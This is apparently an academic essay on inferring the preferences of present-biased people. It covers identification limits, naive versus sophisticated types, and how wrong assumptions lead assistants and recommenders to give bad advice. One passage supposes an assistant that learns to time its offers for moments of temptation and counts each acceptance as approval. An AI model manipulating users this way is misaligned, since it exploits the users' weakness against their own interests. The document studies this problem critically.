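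By Theorem 9, if the two functions give the next period different weights, the same problem arises in every environment where at least one choice affects what situation comes next. Long-run value gives the next period full weight and a present-biased person doesn't, so the theorem applies to almost any setting in which a learner might observe such a person.

Neither theorem accounts for how plausible the partner is. In the gym example, a learner given the price list would rule out the middle row, and one given information about how tiring exercise is would rule out the bottom row.

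The paper's theorems also don't cover a learner that has the right discount function and is wrong only about awareness. The top two gym rows give one example showing that the trouble can occur there too. Both rows use the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and a learner can't distinguish them using a naive person's record. But at α = 3, a sophisticated person would buy the membership 5 percent of the time with the first set of rewards and half the time with the second.

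In a longer paper on learners with a wrong model of behaviour, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in an exponential discount factor can leave the learned rewards nearly unrelated to the true ones. The proof relies on the fact that when two very different reward functions produce the same behaviour, any single answer must be far from at least one of them. In the gym example, any single estimate of what exercise is worth to a sophisticated person is off by at least 7 for one of the two people who act alike. The paper's result describes the worst case, and the paper leaves hyperbolic discounting to future work.

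### Two carts that can refute a type

Data from several environments can expose a wrong assumption about people's awareness of their bias when data from one environment cannot. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) looks for patterns of choice that rule out naivety or sophistication whatever the person's preferences are. The observer sees only people's choices, not their plans.

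A simplified version of the examples has two streets and a food cart that moves overnight. The walker picks a street and then a place to eat on it.

| Permanent places | Cart sells | Cart on street A | Cart on street B | Type ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a café on each street | donuts | takes B, eats at the café | takes A, eats at the café | naive |
| a donut shop on each street | salad | takes A, eats a donut | takes B, eats a donut | sophisticated |

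In the donut cart case, a naive walker who takes street B must be planning to eat at B's café, the only place there, so she must prefer it to A's café, which was also available. The next day she takes A, so she must prefer A's café to B's. No fixed taste fits both days, not even a dislike of one street, because she avoids each street in turn. A sophisticated walker who wants to keep away from donuts would make the same choices.

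In the salad cart example, a sophisticated walker knows that she will eat a donut on either street. Taking A on the first day therefore implies that she prefers a donut on A, while taking B on the second implies the opposite. The two choices are consistent if she is naive, because she follows the salad cart each day and then gives in to a donut.

The general conditions extend this reasoning. The naive model requires that, in any group of observations, the streets the person chose together offer at least one option missing from the streets they rejected. For the sophisticated model, the observer first works out what the person would have got on a rejected street. This is possible if that street offers nothing new compared with an earlier day and still has what the person chose then. The preferences this reveals must not be circular. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that when no two first steps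 in the data are the same, the data can come from a given type if and only if they meet that type's condition.

The tests assume that people's tastes stay the same, that people don't make mistakes, and that they care only about where they walk and what they eat. A walker who hates the smell of frying would avoid the donut cart without being tempted by it. Someone unsure what they will feel like eating might follow the salad cart to keep the choice open. One pair of days is therefore weak evidence, and a pattern over many days is stronger.

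For ordinary spending and saving, such tests are much harder to find. Freeman cites Blow and colleagues' result that this kind of data cannot distinguish naive present bias from no present bias. Blow and colleagues also proposed a test for sophistication, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that it accepts some data that no sophisticated person with quasi-hyperbolic weights would produce.

### Why some assumption has to stay

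All these tests compare a few ways of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that knows nothing about how people plan. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because some way of planning would turn that reward into that behaviour. The donut walker might want nothing and walk that route mechanically, or she might get a reward from each step she happens to take.

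Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because those two explanations are among the simplest available. An explanation in which she wants the reverse of everything she seems to want, and plans as badly as possible, is also about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. Treating people as planners with some β and β̂ is one such assumption. Under it, data can favour naivety or sophistication, but they can't show that the assumption itself is right.

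### Learning awareness and rewards together

A learner can use that framework and still treat awareness as unknown. How much it can then infer from one walk depends on what other information it has.

If the learner knows all the rewards, the donut walk is 138 times as likely to come from a naive walker as from a sophisticated one. The detour is only about 8 times as likely to come from a sophisticated walker, who takes it 99.4 percent of the time, as from a naive one, who takes it 12 percent of the time. The first ratio is larger because, as seen from the corner, the street is about 2.5 units worse than the detour for a sophisticated walker, while the detour is only 1 unit worse than the street for a naive one.

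The odds shrink when the learner is unsure about rewards. In the table, the café's value is 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the walker's feeling about the street ranges from −4 (dislike) to 4 (liking) in steps of 2. The learner starts out treating all values as equally likely.

| What the learner doesn't know | Donut walk: odds for naive | Detour: odds for sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| only the walker's type | 138 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
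| also her feeling about the street | 11 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| also the café's value | 2.4 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| also both of these | 1.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

With both unknown, a learner that started at even odds would be about 65 percent sure of the right type after either walk. If it allowed an even wider range of feelings about the street, the odds would approach 1 to 1. If that range included both a liking of 7 and a dislike of 7, more walks of the same kind would not be enough to identify the type. The learner would then have to choose between "naive" and "sophisticated but very fond of this street" by its prior alone.

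The result of any joint inference therefore depends partly on the prior. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior on a bounded interval. The bounds keep extreme tastes from explaining everything and affect how strongly a walk appears to favour one type. Narrow bounds are reasonable for how someone feels about an ordinary street, but they are harder to justify for the benefit someone gets from exercise or cigarettes.

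### Which observations help most

The most useful observation is the first step the same person takes when the temptation is removed. Suppose the donut shop closes for a week. A naive walker makes the same choice at the corner, because she never expected to stop for a donut, but a sophisticated walker no longer needs the detour she took to avoid the shop.

One such walk by Beth can expose the error. She now takes the street 88 percent of the time, whereas a naive walker who disliked it by 7 would take it 0.64 percent of the time, so seeing her there favours the right explanation by 138 to 1. The error about the donut walker takes a little longer to expose. She still takes the detour about one day in eight, whereas a sophisticated walker with a liking of 7 for the street would take it only about once in 8,500 days, because the street would now offer her both the café and the walk she likes.

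Freeman's tests with added dates apply the same idea to deadlines, and his 2016 draft extends them to partial naivety. With quasi-hyperbolic weights and a rich enough choice of tasks, a person will sometimes finish later because of a date they don't use if and only if β̂ is above β. They will sometimes finish earlier if and only if β̂ is below 1. A partially naive person can therefore do both. Take someone with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.6 who has to write the report:

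- If the third film is worth 8, adding the fourth Saturday to the second and third moves them from the third to the second. They foresee that on the third they would put it off.
- If the third film is worth 7, adding the third Saturday to the second and fourth moves them from the second to the fourth. They wrongly expect to write on the third.

An observer who knew the film values could conclude that β̂ lies between 7/13 and 8/13. Freeman recommends using no more than three options to compare people's awareness, because with four, a partially sophisticated person can move earlier when a fully sophisticated one would not. The main practical weakness is that people may show few reversals of either kind, as happened in Freeman and Laughren's experiment with online chores.

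The next kind of observation is a choice in which awareness can't matter, such as a choice between only two dates for a task, or a lunch order that nobody can change later. These choices don't show whether people are aware of their bias, but they show people's tastes either way, which makes other evidence much stronger. Learning the café's value this way would raise the odds from the donut walk from 2.4:1 to 138:1.

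Forecasts also help distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones. A naive walker asked at the corner would name the café, while a sophisticated walker who loved the street would usually predict the donut. Forecasts about a change are more informative than forecasts about routine, because some people, like the smoker, correctly forecast a familiar habit without understanding their bias.

Stated prices are weaker evidence for a learner with only one user, because one person's answers are noisy and the calculations depend on how that person values money. Heidhues and Strack, for example, use the amount a person would pay in each period to continue without having done the task.

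Whether someone accepts or declines a commitment is even weaker evidence. Abbring and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to restrict their later choices could be a promising way to measure present bias, since it reflects an expected change of mind. But the gym members who signed up both to go more and to go less are a reason for caution about this measure.

Another day of the same behaviour in the same place is the least useful observation, though usually the easiest to collect. If the learner assumes the wrong type and can adjust the rewards freely, a year of walks past the donut shop will give it a more precise estimate of a fondness for the street that she may not have.

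## How the error reaches an assistant's recommendations

If a learner misinterprets a person's walk past a donut shop, the error does harm only when an assistant uses the resulting estimates to arrange lunch, plan a route or decide whether to offer help.

### Donuts for someone who set out for the café

Suppose the naive walker asks an assistant to arrange her lunch. The assistant can book the café and lead her there by the detour, which has a long-run value of V − 2, or order donuts, which has a long-run value of 0. It has seen her take one walk, which ended in the donut shop. Before that walk, it considered café values of 0, 4, 8 and 12 equally likely.

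If the assistant assumes she is sophisticated, its estimate of V after the walk averages 1.3. Subtracting the burden of the detour makes the café seem worth −0.7, so the assistant orders donuts. An assistant that assumes she is naive has an average estimate of 4.2 and books the café. V is really 8, so wrongly assuming she is sophisticated leaves her 6 worse off. An assistant that had never watched her would also have booked the café, because its estimate of V would still average 6.

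Whether the error changes the advice depends on how close the decision is. In this table, the extra penalty for getting her to the café can be any amount, not just the 2 for the detour.

| Extra cost of the café | Advice if assumed sophisticated | Advice if assumed naive | Best for her | Loss from the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1.3 | café | café | café | none |
| 1.3 to 4.2 | donuts | café | café | 3.8 to 6.7 |
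| 4.2 to 8 | donuts | donuts | café | none |
| over 8 | donuts | donuts | donuts | none |

In the third row both assistants are wrong, because even a learner with the right model can infer little about V from a single walk. With more walks, the two estimates move towards 0 and 8, so the assistants eventually disagree at every cost in between.

Awareness also makes no difference to the advice when people who know about their bias and people who don't would make the same mistake, as in a two-period problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. If a task takes 6 units of effort today or 10 tomorrow, and effort today feels twice as heavy, both will put it off. Advice to do it today would save either of them 4 units of effort.

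### An errand the long way round

Beth, the sophisticated walker, has to post a parcel on a Sunday, when the donut shop is closed. The parcel is heavy, so the detour would lower her utility by 2.5. She doesn't mind the street, but her assistant has seen her take the detour to lunch once and assumes she is naive, so it estimates her dislike of the street at 3.0 on average. Because that is more than 2.5, it recommends the detour, and she ends up 2.5 worse off.

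With the right assumption, the estimate stays at 2.0, where it started, and the assistant sends her down the street. This is partly luck. If the detour's penalty had been 1.5, both assistants would have sent her on the detour, because their priors already made it likely that she disliked the street.

At lunchtime the same false belief is harmless. An assistant that thinks the street costs Beth 3 and the detour costs her 2 will recommend the detour, which she would have taken anyway.

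### Help that the naive walker turns down

An assistant that makes offers also has to predict and interpret the responses. Suppose that at the corner it offers the naive walker a lock that blocks her payment card at the donut shop that day, for a fee of 1 that she pays later. With the lock, she would walk down the street and eat at the café, for a long-run value of 7 instead of 0.

The naive walker sees no use for the lock because she expects to reach the café anyway. From the corner, her plan is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 without the lock and 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 with it, so with softmax choice at α = 2, she refuses the lock 73 percent of the time. A sophisticated walker compares 3.5 for the lock with 3 for the detour and accepts the lock 73 percent of the time.

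An assistant that assumes the walker is sophisticated treats her refusal as informed. It reasons that someone who foresees the donut would turn down the lock if she didn't want the café at all (V = 0) or could trust herself to walk past the shop (V = 12). If the four values of V start out equally likely, one refusal raises the combined probability of those two values from 50 to 73 percent. Seven refusals in ten offers raise it to 98 percent, and the assistant would probably stop offering the lock. But a naive walker refuses equally often whatever the café is worth to her, so her refusals contain no information about V.

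If the assistant only suggests the detour, the result is no better, because she will find the detour pointlessly long and ignore the suggestion 88 percent of the time.

### Safeguards that look like waste

The opposite mistake can lead an assistant to remove protection that someone already has. Suppose Beth has told her assistant that she doesn't mind the street. If the assistant still assumes that she is naive, it can explain her detour only as a slip, and it may route her down the street, expecting to raise her long-run value from 6 to 8. If she follows the new route, her long-run value falls to 0, because she gives in at the shop, as she knew she would.

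When the assistant only suggests the street, Beth will almost always say no. The danger is greater with changes that happen by default, such as a new route in a self-driving car or an automatic reorder of groceries. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) gives the examples of people who bind themselves by keeping no junk food at home or taking no credit card to a casino. A shopping assistant could easily treat the lack of snacks as an oversight, and a payment app could offer to help someone who has left their card behind.

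*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* also suggests testing people's motives by offering them a choice between commitment and flexibility. People who know they face temptation should prefer to commit themselves, while people who discount the future because it is uncertain should prefer flexibility. The test works only for people who understand their own motive, because a naive person prefers flexibility too. The gym members who signed contracts both to go more and to go less show that such choices are also noisy.

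### When following directions counts as agreement

Beth follows the assistant's directions on her Sunday errand because she assumes it knows about roadworks. If the learner records this trip as her own choice, the trip counts as new evidence that she dislikes the street. Under the naive model, someone with no dislike of the street would accept a detour costing 2.5 only 8 percent of the time, while someone with a dislike of 4 would accept it 82 percent of the time. The average estimate of her dislike rises from 3.0 to 3.5, and the probability that she has none falls from 8 percent to 1 percent. The assistant will now recommend a detour even when it costs more, and if she follows that advice too, the estimate will rise again.

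The learner created this evidence itself. Someone who follows directions without weighing them would follow them whether or not she liked the street, so the trip should not change the estimate.

Timing can produce a similar loop for the naive walker. If the assistant suggests a donut while she is at the corner, she will accept about once in 3,000 times, because she plans to eat at the café. At the shop door, she will accept 88 percent of the time. An assistant trained to make suggestions that people accept would learn to wait until she reaches the door, and if it counts each acceptance as approval, it will grow more confident that she wants donuts. A learner that models these replies as choices made on the spot would eventually correct itself. Her awareness of her bias doesn't affect what she chooses at the door, and her occasional refusals there are strong evidence that she values the café.

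### What a rational-actor model makes of a dieter

Peysakhovich also tested what reward learners infer from the simulated walkers who go around a donut to reach a kale smoothie. The walkers' impulsive system gives the donut a reward of 1 and the smoothie 0, while their deliberate system gives the donut −1 and the smoothie 1. Overriding the impulsive system carries a penalty of ψ times the reward that system forgoes.

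When both snacks are within reach, the donut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. When they choose one step ahead, the limit rises to 3.3, because the impulsive system discounts the future more steeply (with a discount factor of 0.6 a step, against 0.99 for the other system). The experiment set ψ at 5, so someone choosing between two equally distant snacks would pick the smoothie only from at least two steps away.

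The learners received 50 noisy walks on a grid and the true discount rates. A learner that assumed a rational actor inferred that these people like donuts, because they eat the donut whenever they start close to it, and a rational actor would do so only for a positive reward. If an assistant using this estimate had to choose between offering such a person a donut or nothing, it would offer the donut. Peysakhovich argues that such interventions would leave people worse off, though the experiment doesn't simulate them.

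The study also tested learners that assumed one version of its model on walkers who followed the other, which is the closest thing to the missing cross-test. In the "sophisticated" version, the impulsive system anticipates that the deliberate one will overrule it later, and in the "naive" version it doesn't. A learner that assumed the naive version drew wrong conclusions from sophisticated walkers, much as the rational-actor learner did. A learner that assumed the sophisticated version still ranked the snacks correctly when the walkers were naive. But these labels describe what the impulsive system foresees, rather than what the whole person foresees, as β̂ does, so we can't conclude from this result which mistake about present bias is safer.

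### Recommenders and the people who use them

In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck recall that one of them chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. A recommender would infer a taste for long epics from the order alone and the opposite from the viewing record alone.

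The model gives each item an enrichment, which is what the user gains from it, and a temptation, which affects only whether the user picks it. People choose the item with the highest weighted sum of the two. Suppose someone weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.5, and a clip with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 6 scores 5. Adding the clip to a list with only the documentary therefore lowers this person's gain from 8 to 2. In a standard recommender's model, an extra option can't make people worse off, because they can ignore it.

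Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who chose among recommended items and activities off the platform. Their recommender accounts for the chance that the user will choose something else, and it produced more enrichment than systems based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Recommending only worthwhile items did badly when the alternatives were more tempting and less worthwhile. For example, recommending cat videos helps if the user would otherwise gamble online. A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens database but simulated clicks, and it scored the recommenders in a simulation built from the model's own estimates, so it can't show that real viewers choose this way.

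These simulated users choose from the options in front of them and never act on a forecast of their own behaviour. A student who deletes a video app before an exam would be hard to distinguish from one who dislikes the videos. Time spent is no better a guide to what users want, because *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users as having an impulsive system that can move them on to the next item without their considering whether to leave. Longer sessions reliably mean happier users only if that system plays no part.

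Some users fight back by ignoring content they would enjoy, to teach the algorithm what they really want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the deliberate system decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive system decides for how long. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to a user who is working, and a distracting one is worth 8 but keeps them listening twice as long. When most other users prefer the distracting song, refusing it pays only if the user's horizon is longer than

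10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions.

Users with shorter horizons give in, and the algorithm keeps playing the distracting song. Adding a button that signals disinterest, at a small loss to the user (here 1), reduces the required horizon to 3.5. But Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and respond strategically. Someone who doesn't expect the song to distract them has no reason to press the button, and not pressing it would look like being content with the song.

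### Assistants that infer people's limits

Several recent assistants estimate a person's limitations while helping them. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) designed one that gives advice and learns from the person's reaction. The simulated person picks the action that looks best to them, then switches to the suggested one with a probability that depends on how much better it looks. Because a bias can make good advice look bad, the assistant infers biases and rewards together. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, it did better than both an assistant that ignored biases and systems that learned the rewards and then took over the decisions.

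*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) describes an assistant that adapts its help to each user's memory. Simulated users look at an object, then have to remember it to choose the correct exit from a maze. The assistant estimates from their movements how fast they forget. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of the object, and to tell the most forgetful which way to go, since they would forget a reminder at once. An assistant for present-biased people could do something similar, giving naive people warnings and sophisticated people easy ways to commit in advance. Its job would be harder because it would have to infer what the person wants, while the maze assistant already knows which exit the user wants.

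A person may also refuse a proposal because it is too hard to judge. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the example of a large rewrite of a program, which may be an improvement but takes too long to check. In their model, the chance of acceptance rises with the proposal's value and falls with its distance from what the person already has. They prove that a person will probably refuse the proposals that reveal most about that person's difficulty in judging them. In a simulated task where judging was hard, their assistant reached the user's goal 52 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for one that looked only one step ahead. When judging was easier, the method brought no gain.

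*From Observation to Intervention* has a more discouraging result. In its model, people try options and may misperceive how well they turn out. If the misperception is of a fixed kind, a biased person in one environment acts exactly like an unbiased person in another, and no classifier that saw only their actions did better than chance at telling them apart. People who discount bad news about options they already favour are easier to detect, if the assistant may make a favoured option fail repeatedly and see who keeps choosing it. In simulations this took 16 to 27 rounds, which the paper considers far too disruptive for real use. It also says that assistants should never fabricate outcomes. A language model in the observer's role also picked up signs of bias during such interventions, but it was poorly calibrated about when to call someone biased.

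None of these assistants estimates how well people foresee their own present bias. All the results come from simulations, and the assistants had a suitable model of the person's limitation from the start. The practice of treating a person's response to help as evidence about both their wishes and their limits still applies here.

### Asking, and staying unsure

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to treat both types as possible. If it starts by giving naive and sophisticated equal probability, its average estimate for the café after the donut walk is 3.3, which is above the detour's penalty of 2, so it books the café. After Beth's detour, its estimate of her dislike is 2.3, below the errand's 2.5, so it sends her down the street. Both recommendations are now correct, though the second only narrowly.

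The assistant can learn more by asking a question, which is a small inconvenience compared with a loss of 6 at lunch. Suppose it had asked the naive walker, just after she set off down the street, where she expected to eat. She would have named the café, an answer that a sophisticated walker on that street would give only if she valued the café at 12. That answer, followed by a donut, raises the probability that she is naive from 71 to 97 percent and the estimate of V from 3.3 to 5.2.

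*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) builds an assistant for people's digital lives around their stated intentions. Such statements are good evidence of what people want but poor evidence of what they will do. *Not Now, Ask Later*, which the paper cites, reports that people loosen their behaviour-change programmes over time but expect to tighten them again very soon. An assistant that took that expectation at face value would plan for a change that doesn't happen. People can also be wrong about what they want, as when a smoker sincerely overrates cigarettes.

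An assistant that infers a wish for the café would do better to ask the walker and let her put it in her own words than to fill in the answer for her. In the experiment in *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), some participants retyped, word for word, three goals that a language model had written for them. They felt less ownership of these goals, especially when the model lacked their knowledge of themselves. The study relied mainly on self-reports over two weeks, so it doesn't establish whether people achieve less with such goals.

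### A lock that she can undo

A naive person sees no benefit in a commitment, so its price strongly affects whether she accepts it. If the card lock is free, the naive walker at the corner is indifferent and accepts half the time. If she would otherwise eat a donut, each free offer gains her 4 on average, compared with 1.9 when the lock has a fee of 1.

The lock should also be reversible, in case the café is closed or the assistant has misjudged her. But it won't help if she can undo it instantly at the shop door, where she will want to. At the door she values the donut at 5 and the café at 4, so undoing the lock has to involve slightly more than 1 unit of immediate trouble. That is enough to stop her, and someone with a good reason to undo the lock would lose only that much. For a person with β = 0.3, the trouble would have to exceed 4.6, which would also make it harder to undo the lock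 for a good reason.

A half-hour delay in unlocking the card may work better than making the card a hassle to unlock. The walker can still change her plans for any reason she sees in advance, and the delay blocks only the impulse she feels at the door.

The assistant could instead show her what she has done in the past, for example that she set out for the café on eight of the last ten days and ate a donut on most of them. If this brought her β̂ below 0.56, she would take the detour without needing a lock. One such message probably wouldn't be enough for a completely naive person, since information about past visits lowered the average β̂ by only 0.08 in the gym experiment.

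An assistant that holds the walker to this morning's plan when she is at the door and wants a donut is open to the charge of paternalism, because it has decided which of her wishes counts. Judging by long-run value doesn't settle the matter. Peysakhovich counts it as an advantage of the two-system model that it makes clear whether an intervention helps, but this depends on assuming that the deliberate system's rewards are the person's true ones. An assistant can also misjudge the rewards used to calculate long-run value. Throughout the street example, a donut gives 10 now and −10 later, so a lock never reduces her long-run value. If the later harm were only 4, each donut would be worth 6, and the lock would take that away from someone who didn't like the café.

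The best reply is that the assistant can't avoid taking a side. If it orders donuts because the walker usually eats them, it favours what she wants at the door over what she wanted at the corner. But it can leave the decision with her. De Peuter and Kaski defend advice over automation partly because people can quickly reject bad suggestions. I find this persuasive for sophisticated people, who know what they are turning down. It is weaker for naive people, who will reject the suggestions they most need and may accept a free lock only because they expect never to notice it. If the assistant showed the walker her own record before offering the lock, she could at least agree to it knowing what it is for.
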